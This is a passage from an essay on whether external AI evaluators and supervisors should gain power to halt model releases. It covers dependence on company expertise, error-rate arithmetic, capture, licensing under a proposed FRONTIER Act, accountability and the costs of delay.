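Evaluators have moved faster than that so far. METR went from one employee on a three-week visit in March 2026 to six employees with publication rights in October. The companies needed outside approval after several embarrassing incidents, and they were under pressure from their own staff and from Washington. Those conditions may not last, and a voluntary arrangement can end quickly. The comparison with parliaments suggests that evaluators should get their new rights into contracts or laws while the companies still want their approval.

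Reviewers also depend more than most legislators on the expertise of those they oversee. A deputy who opposed Vietnam's railway could judge for himself whether the country could afford the debt, but a reviewer of an AI model often needs the company's engineers to explain the test results. The reviewer may also have worked for the company or hope to. As Rosenbacke and colleagues say, rules that require reviewers to declare their interests and wait between jobs can reduce this dependence and make it more visible, but cannot remove it.

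Finally, unlike Kuwait's deputies, evaluators are not elected. METR's staff have a reputation and donors, which are enough for writing a critical report but give them a much weaker claim to overrule a company on the public's behalf.

### Whether reviewers should gain power

Evaluators can be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative beyond the test setting. If dangerous models are rare, most of the models that even a fairly accurate panel stops will be safe. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a panel stops 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It stops 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so 86% of the models it stops are safe.

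Those stops can still be worthwhile. In this example, the panel does more good than harm if one dangerous release does more than about six times as much harm as one mistaken stop (98/16). A dangerous release could kill people, whereas a mistaken stop of a few weeks loses money. An appeal improves the ratio by shortening mistaken stops. The case for stopping a release is much weaker when the ban is permanent or the model's worst failures would be cheap to repair.

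Capture is harder to deal with. Hot Air argues that the leading evaluators come from the same movement as Anthropic's founders and share some of its funders, so Amodei's law would put the company's associates in charge of its rivals. The piece is polemical, but the pool of experts is small, and people who know each other well may share blind spots, which rules against owning shares do not address. It would help to use several evaluators with different backgrounds and to have someone other than the company being evaluated assign them.

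Licensing evaluators can also create a barrier for the developers who must hire them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest AI developers hire licensed private organisations to judge their safety plans. amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, warns that if only a few firms qualify and every appointment takes months, the shortage will work like a ban. The bill applies this duty only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, and it requires a yearly check on whether there are enough assessors. A shortage would therefore not affect smaller companies for now, though a later Congress could lower the threshold.

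In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI safe but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This is a fair worry about any veto, including that of the Parlement of Paris, whose judges were not accountable to voters.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes several answers to this worry. The supervisor could halt only the actions on a published list, an emergency stop would be short, and only a separate body could extend it. The company would have the right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions *not* to act, because the Swiss regulator failed by holding back. These limits would leave a supervisor with much less power than the European Parliament or the French Constitutional Council eventually acquired, which seems right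 for an unelected body.

Delay worries companies most, because a rival may use the time to catch up. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so a leading company can evidently bear a voluntary delay of that length. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar considers a slower pace insufficient and wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A supervisor who can only postpone such a model will not satisfy him, because the company may still build it after the delay.
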